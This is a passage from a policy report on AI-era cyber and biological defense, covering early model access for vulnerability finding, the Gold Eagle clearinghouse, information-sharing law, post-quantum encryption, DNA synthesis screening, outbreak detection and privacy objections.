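Good measures of success would be how many of the flaws Mythos found were genuine, how many the makers repaired, and how many customers installed the repairs. The total number found is a poor measure, since finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired. Ogles gave no figures for genuine flaws, repairs, or installations, so his account is good evidence of what the release was for, but not of how much safer it made anyone.

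The release also puts companies without access at a disadvantage. A small software company, for example, can't use Mythos to check its own code, and a security company may lose customers to a competitor that has access. The benefits also bring extra work. If the 50 companies publish hundreds of patches, everyone else has to install them quickly with the same staff as before, because each patch shows attackers where to look.

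Every new user is another opportunity for theft or misuse, so Anthropic has a reason not to invite everyone. But it could admit smaller companies in stages, or let a trusted organization scan their code for them. The case for admitting only large companies gets weaker as rival models catch up, because attackers can then use similar tools while small defenders are still denied this one.

Early access can also end suddenly. In June, the government restrictions that interrupted access to Fable also took Mythos offline, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A few weeks later, a senior official said models like Mythos would help the government itself look for flaws.

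### Gold Eagle

The official was describing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on July 14. It brings together the Treasury Department, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, open-source software providers and operators of critical infrastructure. Companies take part voluntarily. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces its legal basis to Section 2(d) of the June executive order, the same order that created the classified benchmark.

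Anyone can report a software flaw through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) explains that people can report anonymously or leave their contact details and join the discussion with the software's maker. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and that nobody is already working on it. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on repairs. VINCE also publishes flaws and suggested remedies, which is useful once a patch exists but would help attackers before then.

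Gold Eagle could help the team with 220 reports a month by removing the duplicates and identifying the 11 serious flaws, and its engineers might help write the patches. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

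Gold Eagle can do much less about installation. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate repairs, with no power to order them. The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle relies on the government's existing authorities and resources, so it is unlikely to provide new money for a utility that can't afford to replace an old controller.

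Security is another worry, because a collection of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. At launch, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day. In November, intruders got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, which houses Gold Eagle. Companies have good reason to ask how the Treasury stores Gold Eagle's data, though the breach doesn't show that the data is exposed.

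The program has also lost one of its main advocates, Sean Cairncross, who presented Gold Eagle to the press as national cyber director. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that Trump fired him and that Kirsten Davies, a former head of cybersecurity at Unilever, replaced him.

### What CISA does

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the lead civilian agency for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. It keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, so an operator who can install only a few patches this month can fix those flaws first. Gold Eagle, by contrast, tries to deal with flaws before attackers use them.

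CISA also oversees a system that helps civilian federal agencies detect and block intruders. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026) reports that the authority for that system was due to expire in September, but lawmakers moved to extend it to December 11.

The June order gives CISA another task, and Ogles said his subcommittee would watch how well the agency turns early access to models into practical guidance and repairs for operators. On July 15, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner organizations in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued guidance on best practices. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) presents the guidance as part of a wider push for coordinated disclosure and more secure software. CISA can distribute guidance easily, but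 it needs staff to help utilities follow it. The agency lost hundreds of employees in 2025, and how many it can hire back depends on its appropriation.

### The law on sharing threat information

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks. A bank that tells its competitors about one might break antitrust or privacy law, and its warning could become evidence in a lawsuit over its own poor security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, and distinct from the agency CISA) reduces these risks. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) lists an antitrust exemption, protection for attorney-client privilege, and confidential treatment of business information that companies give the government. The law also overrides conflicting state laws.

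Tatyana Bolton, who heads the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, defended the cyber information-sharing law after attacks on water and wastewater systems in several states in July. In Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), she said that companies' reports let the government recognize large campaigns across industries and warn the likely next victims. Brown credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI contained the group's activity in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. This shows that sharing is useful, though some of it might have happened without the law.

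The law doesn't remove every legal doubt. In July, while it was in force, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Without the law, companies would have even more reason to hesitate. An official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law expired.

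Congress has nevertheless let the law lapse twice, first during the shutdown in fall 2025 and again in early 2026. The latest stopgap funding law keeps it in force until December 11. Thirty-five business associations want a longer extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill would extend the law through 2035. It would also require the government to be able to share warnings in real time and to offer technical help to organizations that use them, and that help could matter more to a small utility than the warnings.

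Two disputes could block a long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that any such renewal include a provision on speech. The defense bill is also disputed, mainly over the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers fear it will fail for the first time in decades. Congress could put another short extension into the next stopgap funding bill, but companies are less likely to invest in automatic sharing systems if their legal protection may expire in a few months.

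### Upgrading encryption

Some flaws are in the mathematics of encryption, which many programs use to keep data secret. On December 2, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. It called on operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand attacks from both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. Quantum computers could solve some of the mathematical problems behind today's encryption far faster than ordinary computers can.

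The identities of the companies that made the discoveries are not public. An official declined to name them and said that the warning concerned a different discovery from one Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to questions. But WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that both signed a statement supporting the government's guidance, along with Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

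On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the American post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace today's encryption. Anthropic says in Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* that the results have no practical consequences for current security systems. Outside experts agree that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, and they still recommend upgrading to the new standards. They also want organizations to build systems that make it easy to switch encryption methods, in case a later discovery goes further.

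The government's statements differ in tone. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both can be true because the NSA, like Zervigon in 2025, is concerned about encrypted data that adversaries are already collecting to decrypt later.

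Suppose an organization needs four years to upgrade its encryption, its data must stay secret for ten years, and someone learns to break the old encryption eight years from now. Everything an adversary intercepts during the upgrade will become readable while it is still sensitive. If the organization finished in one year and sent data at a steady rate, only a quarter as much would be at risk. Nothing it does now can protect data that an adversary has already copied.

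The upgrade to post-quantum encryption is slow because nearly everything uses encryption. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* sets out the steps, including an inventory of everywhere an organization uses encryption. The NSA prioritizes the built-in features that let a device check that its software is genuine, since they may be impossible to change after purchase. Operators should demand post-quantum protection in new equipment and plan to replace some of what they have. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix right away.

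The timetables vary widely. A June order gives federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, while American and British cybersecurity authorities have set a goal of early 2031. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, responded to the news by moving its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Web traffic is probably the easier part, because a few large companies can upgrade much of the web at once, whereas a factory or hospital has to upgrade its own devices.

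### Power, water and hospital equipment that nobody can patch

A better AI model doesn't help if an old machine can't run the patch it writes. Power stations and waterworks often keep their control equipment for decades, sometimes after its maker has gone out of business. Even when a patch exists, installing it may mean stopping a pump or turbine. Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and infusion pumps, because a faulty patch could injure a patient and staff may need the manufacturer's approval to install one.

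Operators can still make this equipment harder to reach and limit the damage from a break-in:

- **Power.** A utility can separate the computers that control its equipment from those that handle email and billing. It can also practice restarting the grid after a shutdown.
- **Water.** A waterworks can take its pump controls off the public internet and replace factory-set passwords. Physical limits on chemical dosing can prevent poisoning even if an intruder controls the software, and staff who know how to work the valves by hand can keep water flowing.
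- **Hospitals.** A hospital can put old devices on their own part of the network and allow only the connections they need. Paper procedures let doctors keep treating patients while the computers are down.

Unlike patches, these measures also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they are especially valuable when attackers can discover new flaws quickly. But isolation is rarely complete. A scanner has to send its images to doctors, and an engineer may need remote access to a pumping station 50 miles away. Each connection is a possible way in, and AI could help an intruder find it.

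### Operators without staff

Small operators often have no one to act on warnings about security flaws. The water industry's information-sharing center takes part in Gold Eagle and passes relevant findings to its members, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Members can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly. A city utility with a security team can act on a warning the same day, but in a small town the warning may go to an employee who also reads the meters and repairs the pipes. That employee will get many more warnings as AI finds more flaws.

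Software makers could take over some of the work by installing patches automatically, which is usually the best answer for office computers. Automatic patching is riskier for a treatment plant, where a faulty update could stop the equipment it was supposed to protect and affect every customer at once. Several small utilities could instead share a security team that knows their equipment, tests each patch on a spare device and visits when something goes wrong.

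The case for cyber defense is therefore strongest for large software companies, which can use a capable model to find flaws and have the engineers to repair them. For small operators, access to such a model matters less than having someone to install patches, isolate old machines and eventually replace them. A program that paid only for finding flaws would give these operators more patches to install without adding staff to install them.

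## The case for investing in biological defense

A vaccine protects people from a virus whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker. It works equally well whether the attacker used Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all. Advocates of biological defense see this as its great advantage over guardrails, which lose value as capable models spread. Goemans and colleagues point out that extra computing power at the time of use narrows the gap between restricted models and those anyone can download.

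Doctors also don't need to know who caused an outbreak before they treat patients. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The patients needed antibiotics long before anyone had established the cause. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found a line running downwind from a military plant.

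Spending on defense against a biological attack can be useful even if no attack happens. The United States funded the vaccine JYNNEOS mainly in case someone used smallpox as a weapon. In 2022, it became the country's main vaccine against mpox, a related disease that was spreading naturally. Even someone who doubts that AI makes an attack much more likely has a reason to support this kind of spending.

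AI companies also support investing in biological defense. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law calls for a government-wide resilience plan that includes biodefense. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint's focus on catastrophic dangers is defensible but also convenient for developers, because it shifts much of the burden to government.

DNA synthesis screening is a partial exception to the general argument because it does nothing against a natural virus, so the case for it depends more on how likely a deliberate attack is.

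### How suppliers screen orders

If a supplier's software finds that an order closely matches a known pathogen or toxin, a specialist decides whether the match indicates a danger, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Even an order for a gene from a dangerous virus may be legitimate, for example if it comes from a vaccine laboratory.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders although no law required it. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and companies had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

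On June 3, 2026, a group that included the heads of the leading AI companies asked Congress to require screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders. In their open letter, published in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they concede that the evidence on how much AI currently contributes to biological threats is "genuinely mixed." They argue that the case for screening predates current models and doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. They also ask suppliers to keep sales records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that gets past screening. The prospect of being traced may also deter attackers.

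### The federal rules of November 2026

President Trump's replacement for the Biden-era screening rule arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months after his own deadline. It comes into full force in October 2027. From then on, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that meet a federal standard. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what those suppliers must do:

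- They run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They verify their customers and report flagged orders to the federal authorities.
- They keep their records for at least eight years.

The main change from the 2024 rule, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves, is the addition of outside checks. NIST will write the standards and test screening software with mock dangerous orders. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

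The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. The 2024 rule regulated their sale, while the new one requires the machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties apply to the researchers who buy the DNA. After a violation, they can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control how their laboratories place orders.

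Most of the remaining gap is in privately funded purchases. Suppose a university team with a federal grant and a start-up with private investors want the same gene in November 2027. The university team has to use an approved supplier, but the start-up can buy from anyone, including a company that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen every order, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

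The policy is also fragile. It rests on executive authority, so a later president could revise it without Congress, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding." If NIST ran out of money to update its standards, suppliers could be approved by passing an outdated test.

### Bills to make screening compulsory

Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced the broadest of the bills, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on January 29, 2026. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who pays. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

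Under the bill, suppliers would screen orders and customers, and inspectors would test the suppliers at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The bill would also create a confidential way to compare suspicious orders across suppliers, since each supplier sees only its own customers.

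As concessions to scientists, the bill would let suppliers offer universities and other established institutions a faster review and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. Both measures would leave specialists more time for orders that need close review, though the faster review could benefit a dangerous person employed by an established institution.

Other bills overlap with this one:

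- The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have NIST improve screening methods and technical standards. The House sent it to the Senate on July 21, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). It would improve the tools without making anyone use them.
- The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would make screening compulsory and restrict which suppliers federal agencies could buy from, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.
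- H.R. 10197, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists as a bipartisan bill on the security of DNA synthesis, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on August 31.
- California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought requirements like those of the Cotton-Klobuchar bill within the state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in 2027. NTI also wants the rules to cover American suppliers' foreign customers. The Senate bill defines a covered company by its sales to people in the United States, so a company that sold only abroad would not be covered.

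Large American suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids have endorsed legislation that would require screening across the whole market. Industries don't usually support their own regulation, but these suppliers already pay for screening and want their cheaper competitors to pay for it too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) still lists regulatory capture among the risks.

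### A test of the screening software

Screening software works best when an order resembles a known threat. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers tested how well it detects threats that have been disguised. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern, changing the sequences in ways that might preserve their function, and ran the new sequences through several of the tools that suppliers use.

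The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The researchers reported the problem to the companies that make the tools, and the companies released fixes before the paper was published. The updated tools flagged, on average, about 97 percent of the designs that the researchers judged most likely to still work.

The whole test took place on computers, and nobody showed that the designs would be dangerous, so the 97 percent figure depends on a prediction about which designs would work. It also reflects the design methods of that time, and better ones may produce sequences that resemble known threats even less. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) returned to this problem the following July in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. The group includes staff of two large DNA suppliers, so the companies that rely on these tools are well aware of the problem.

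One proposed answer is to predict what a sequence would do rather than measure its similarity to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because a working protein must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. It suggests starting with toxins, the easiest case, before moving to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. Until such tools exist, suppliers need to patch their software continually, as operating system makers do, and that work needs funding.

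### Detecting an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the next chance to limit harm is to detect the outbreak while it is small. In 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up a national program that tests sewage for signs of disease. In 2021, it added a program that collects nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at airports, and later began sampling wastewater from aircraft. Both programs started within months because sewers, airports and laboratories already existed.

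In 2022, laboratories found related polioviruses in London's sewage over several months, which suggested that the virus was passing from person to person. Health officials offered extra vaccine doses to the city's children aged one to nine without waiting for the first case of paralysis.

The value of such a warning depends on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose an outbreak doubles every five days, and officials notice it when 0.1 percent of people have caught it instead of 1 percent. That tenfold difference equals about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), so the earlier warning gains about 17 days. In a country of 330 million people, officials would be responding to 330,000 infections instead of 3.3 million.

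Early detection gains the least time against the fastest outbreaks. The same improvement would gain about 33 days if the outbreak doubled every ten days, but only about eight if it doubled every two and a half days. Later delays can also use up the gain. For example, all 17 days would be lost if a laboratory took a week to analyze a sample and officials took ten days to act on the result.

Finding an outbreak when 0.1 percent of people are infected also takes far more sampling than finding it at 1 percent. A program that tests travelers at random needs to test about 300 of them to have a 95 percent chance of including an infected person if 1 percent are infected, but about 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. Testing sewage helps because one sample can represent thousands of people, although each infected person's contribution is heavily diluted.

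Most existing programs look for known diseases. To find a new one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, most of which comes from harmless microbes, and pick out what doesn't belong. This costs more and produces more false alarms. McKnight described to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce a tool that estimates whether someone has engineered a pathogen. The tool came out of work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its result would be important to investigators, but a hospital would need much the same masks and beds whether or not the pathogen was engineered.

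### Masks and clean air

Physical protection can start before anyone has identified the pathogen. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard test. Reusable respirators, which factory workers already wear, have replaceable filters and can last for months. A hospital that stores them doesn't have to rely on daily deliveries of disposable masks during a shortage.

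It is harder to establish how much masks reduce infection across a whole population, because many people wear them badly or not at all. Jason Abaluck, Mushfiq Mobarak and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the Covid pandemic. Free masks and encouragement raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. Most people still didn't wear masks properly, and the trial used cloth and surgical masks, which seal less well than respirators. It is therefore weak evidence of how well good respirators would protect nurses who wear them throughout a shift.

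Cleaner indoor air can protect people without anyone having to persuade them to change their behavior. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. In 2023, ASHRAE, an engineering society whose standards many building codes adopt, published its first standard for controlling infectious particles in indoor air. The standard is voluntary unless a government writes it into law.

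Ultraviolet disinfection has a long but uneven record. William Wells and colleagues put lamps high on the walls of classrooms near Philadelphia, and during a measles epidemic in 1941, far fewer children caught measles there than in classrooms without lamps. Later trials in other schools found less benefit, perhaps because the children also met on buses and at home. Newer lamps emit far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested such lamps in a room-sized chamber and reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 percent. This is strong evidence that the lamps clean the air, but much weaker evidence that they would reduce illness in an ordinary office.

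Combined, these measures can help a great deal even if each is mediocre. Suppose, with invented figures, that each infected person infects two others, that masks cut transmission by 30 percent, and that cleaner air independently cuts it by 35 percent. Each person would infect 1.4 others with masks alone and 1.3 with cleaner air alone, so the outbreak would keep growing. With both, each person would infect 0.91 others (2 × 0.7 × 0.65), and the outbreak would shrink.

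A government can buy respirators in ordinary times and store them for years. Refitting schools, hospitals and offices to provide clean air takes much longer, so the work has to begin long before an outbreak. Neither respirators nor clean air would protect people from a mosquito-borne virus such as chikungunya.

### Vaccines, drugs and stockpiles

Medical defenses are more specific. A vaccine platform is a method that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease by changing one component while keeping most of the production process the same. In a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine, for example, that component is the genetic sequence that the body's cells use to make a viral protein.

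The Covid vaccines showed how quickly a vaccine platform can produce a candidate and what delays its release. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer nine weeks later. Regulators first authorized an mRNA vaccine about eleven months after the genome was published. Most of that time went into testing the vaccines on tens of thousands of people and preparing to manufacture them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to reduce the time from genome to authorization to 100 days.

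To have a vaccine ready in 100 days, researchers would have to do much of the work before the outbreak. They can develop and test a vaccine against one virus from each dangerous family, so that they already know which part of a related virus to target and roughly what dose is safe. Manufacturers need factories that can switch products quickly. Each new vaccine would still need a trial, because a vaccine that is safe for one virus may fail against the next. Even in 100 days, an outbreak that doubled every five days could in theory double 20 times, so masks and clean air would have to slow its spread until the vaccine was ready.

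AI may speed up some of the research. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that several groups have designed proteins that attach to influenza viruses or to the virus that causes Covid. Such proteins might work as treatments or help a detector capture a virus from a sample. Someone could also use the same design methods to create new toxins, so screening and medical research have to develop together.

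Drugs are most useful when doctors have them from the first day. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, 32,000 people received preventive antibiotics, according to the Hindustan Times. Of the 22 people infected, five died. A stockpile can support this kind of response because the bacterium is known and drugs that work against it already exist.

The evidence is thinner for rarer threats. US regulators approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat in 2018 based on animal studies and safety tests in healthy people, since there were no smallpox patients to treat. When researchers later tested it in mpox patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, lesions healed no faster than with a placebo. The drug may still work against smallpox, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stockpiled drug will work. An engineered pathogen might also resist stockpiled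 drugs, in which case the ability to develop new ones would be more valuable.

### When attackers avoid screening

An attacker who expects one supplier to refuse an order will look for another. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so an American screening law would leave much of the market uncovered. ChinaTalk recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US-China talks on AI. Hopkins expects trade to help even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American requirements.

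Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that checks DNA orders without revealing a customer's designs. Governments that fear putting their own companies at a disadvantage could adopt it. But according to the paper, advances in protein design will gradually weaken this kind of screening.

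In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening, write that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have made many current checks inadequate unless they are repaired further. Their goals for 2030 are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen and for 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both goals were met and were independent, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have about a 72 percent chance of being caught. But an attacker would not choose at random, so the suppliers that don't screen matter more than their market share suggests.

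Advocates reply that screening can be worthwhile without stopping every attacker. It forces attackers to take extra steps that require skill and risk exposure, and the records help investigators afterwards. This argument is convincing when the attacker is a novice, but much less so when it is a state laboratory that can make its own DNA. Monrad and colleagues are also starting to work on other points of control, such as contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective.

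### When budgets lapse between crises

Biological defenses need upkeep, and politicians have little reason to pay for it when there is no outbreak. Advocates say these defenses also help against natural outbreaks, and the smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS did work against mpox. But the United States, which once had some 20 million doses, had let most of them expire without replacing them. When mpox began to spread in 2022, the national stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses in the country.

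This pattern continued after Covid. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, which it valued at nearly $500 million. The department said it preferred other platforms it considered safer and more broadly effective. Whatever the merits of that decision, a company that loses a contract will be slower to hire scientists or build a factory for the next one.

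Governments can make funding cuts less likely by choosing defenses that people use every year. Better ventilation also reduces colds and influenza, sewage testing helps hospitals prepare for winter, and a factory that makes seasonal vaccines keeps its trained staff. People who rely on these services would object to cuts. Stockpiled smallpox drugs have no regular users, so governments need long-term contracts to replace them before they expire.

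### When the research is itself dangerous

Scientists sometimes study a pathogen by making it more dangerous, and an accident or theft could then cause the outbreak they hoped to prevent. Later investigations linked the Sverdlovsk deaths to an accidental release from a Soviet weapons program. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, although he died before any trial. More spending on biodefense could put dangerous samples in more laboratories and give more people access to them.

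The Trump administration responded to this danger on July 20, 2026. The White House science office's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (OSTP, 2026) states that the government should not support research, at home or abroad, that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The restricted experiments can help scientists predict how a virus will evolve and develop vaccines before it does.

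The policy does not prohibit developing medical products against bioterrorism, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The line between this work and prohibited research will sometimes be hard to draw, because a researcher may want to know whether a mutated virus would escape a new vaccine. The policy also does not restrict most computer modeling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), it does not prohibit software that could design new biological agents unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern.

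The objection that defensive research could cause a laboratory accident applies to only part of biological defense. Filtering the air in schools, storing respirators, testing sewage and screening DNA orders don't require enhancing a virus, and manufacturers can use harmless proteins to practice switching production to a new vaccine. A government worried about accidents could fund these measures first and require a separate justification for each experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous.

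## Objections to the scope of these proposals

Monitoring accounts, vetting customers and licensing models draw most of the objections because they restrict many people who have done nothing wrong, whereas storing respirators and cleaning indoor air restrict almost nobody. Some critics think the proposals intrude too far into private life or ordinary business. Others think the proposals leave out the harms that AI is already causing.

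### Surveillance and secret flaws

At the June 4 House hearing, Matthew Guariglia testified for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and free expression online. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) argued that Americans' privacy used to depend partly on how expensive it was to watch them, and that AI removes much of that expense. A model could infer from someone's web browsing, social media activity and phone location that the person attends a particular mosque. The government could learn this without probable cause, the grounds for suspicion that police normally need to get a search warrant.

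Guariglia was concerned about the government's use of AI rather than developers' monitoring of their customers. But a developer that scans conversations for signs of an attack also builds a record of what its users ask, and agencies may be able to obtain it. Guariglia asked Congress to reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the NSA uses to make companies hand over digital communications. He also wanted a law to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed such a bill in 2024 by 219 to 199.

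The best reply is that Anthropic discovered the attack on about 30 organizations through monitoring, which allowed it to warn them. A useful warning seldom needs to include private conversations, since an internet address or a sample of malicious code is often enough. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to a threat. However, it lets the government use what it receives for other purposes, including investigations of fraud and the theft of trade secrets. To meet the objection, Congress would have to narrow those permitted uses when it renews the law. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would extend the law through fiscal 2035. If Congress passed that extension without narrowing the permitted uses, it would lose its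 easiest opportunity to do so.

Guariglia also objected to agencies finding software flaws and keeping them secret for spying. The NSA did this with the flaw behind EternalBlue, an exploit that criminals and foreign states later used. In 2017, EternalBlue helped the WannaCry attack spread through hospitals in England. Different people can find the same flaw independently, and Guariglia expects this to happen more often as AI makes searching easier. In his opening statement, Guariglia (2026) complained that the June executive order gives agencies early access to frontier models without ensuring that they won't use this access to find flaws and keep them secret.

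Intelligence agencies can answer that a secret flaw may help them track dangerous people, and that in the past others rarely found the same flaw. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret flaws became public within a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 25 percent chance of becoming public within five years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent (an invented figure), the five-year chance would be about 97 percent. The RAND estimate long predates today's AI models, so it gives little support for hoarding flaws now.

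To meet this objection, Section 3 of the order would need a new clause requiring agencies to tell software makers about any flaw they find through early access. Someone outside the agency could approve exceptions. Outside scrutiny of the government's work may be getting harder. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, days after the order the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

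EFF does support some kinds of cyber defense. Guariglia wants the government to pay for timely updates and for critical software written in memory-safe programming languages, which automatically prevent certain common errors. He attributes at least 65 percent of software vulnerabilities to a lack of this protection.

### Vetted access and the largest companies

Guariglia warned that the order creates a "tiered regime" in which companies in good standing with the administration could get the best cybersecurity tools while others would remain vulnerable. An earlier dispute supports this concern. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. The company had refused to drop contract terms limiting Claude's use in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal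 judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

Defenders of open models worry about concentration even if officials are fair. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that when many products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that if only a few companies have the most capable models, only their employees have the access that serious safety research requires.

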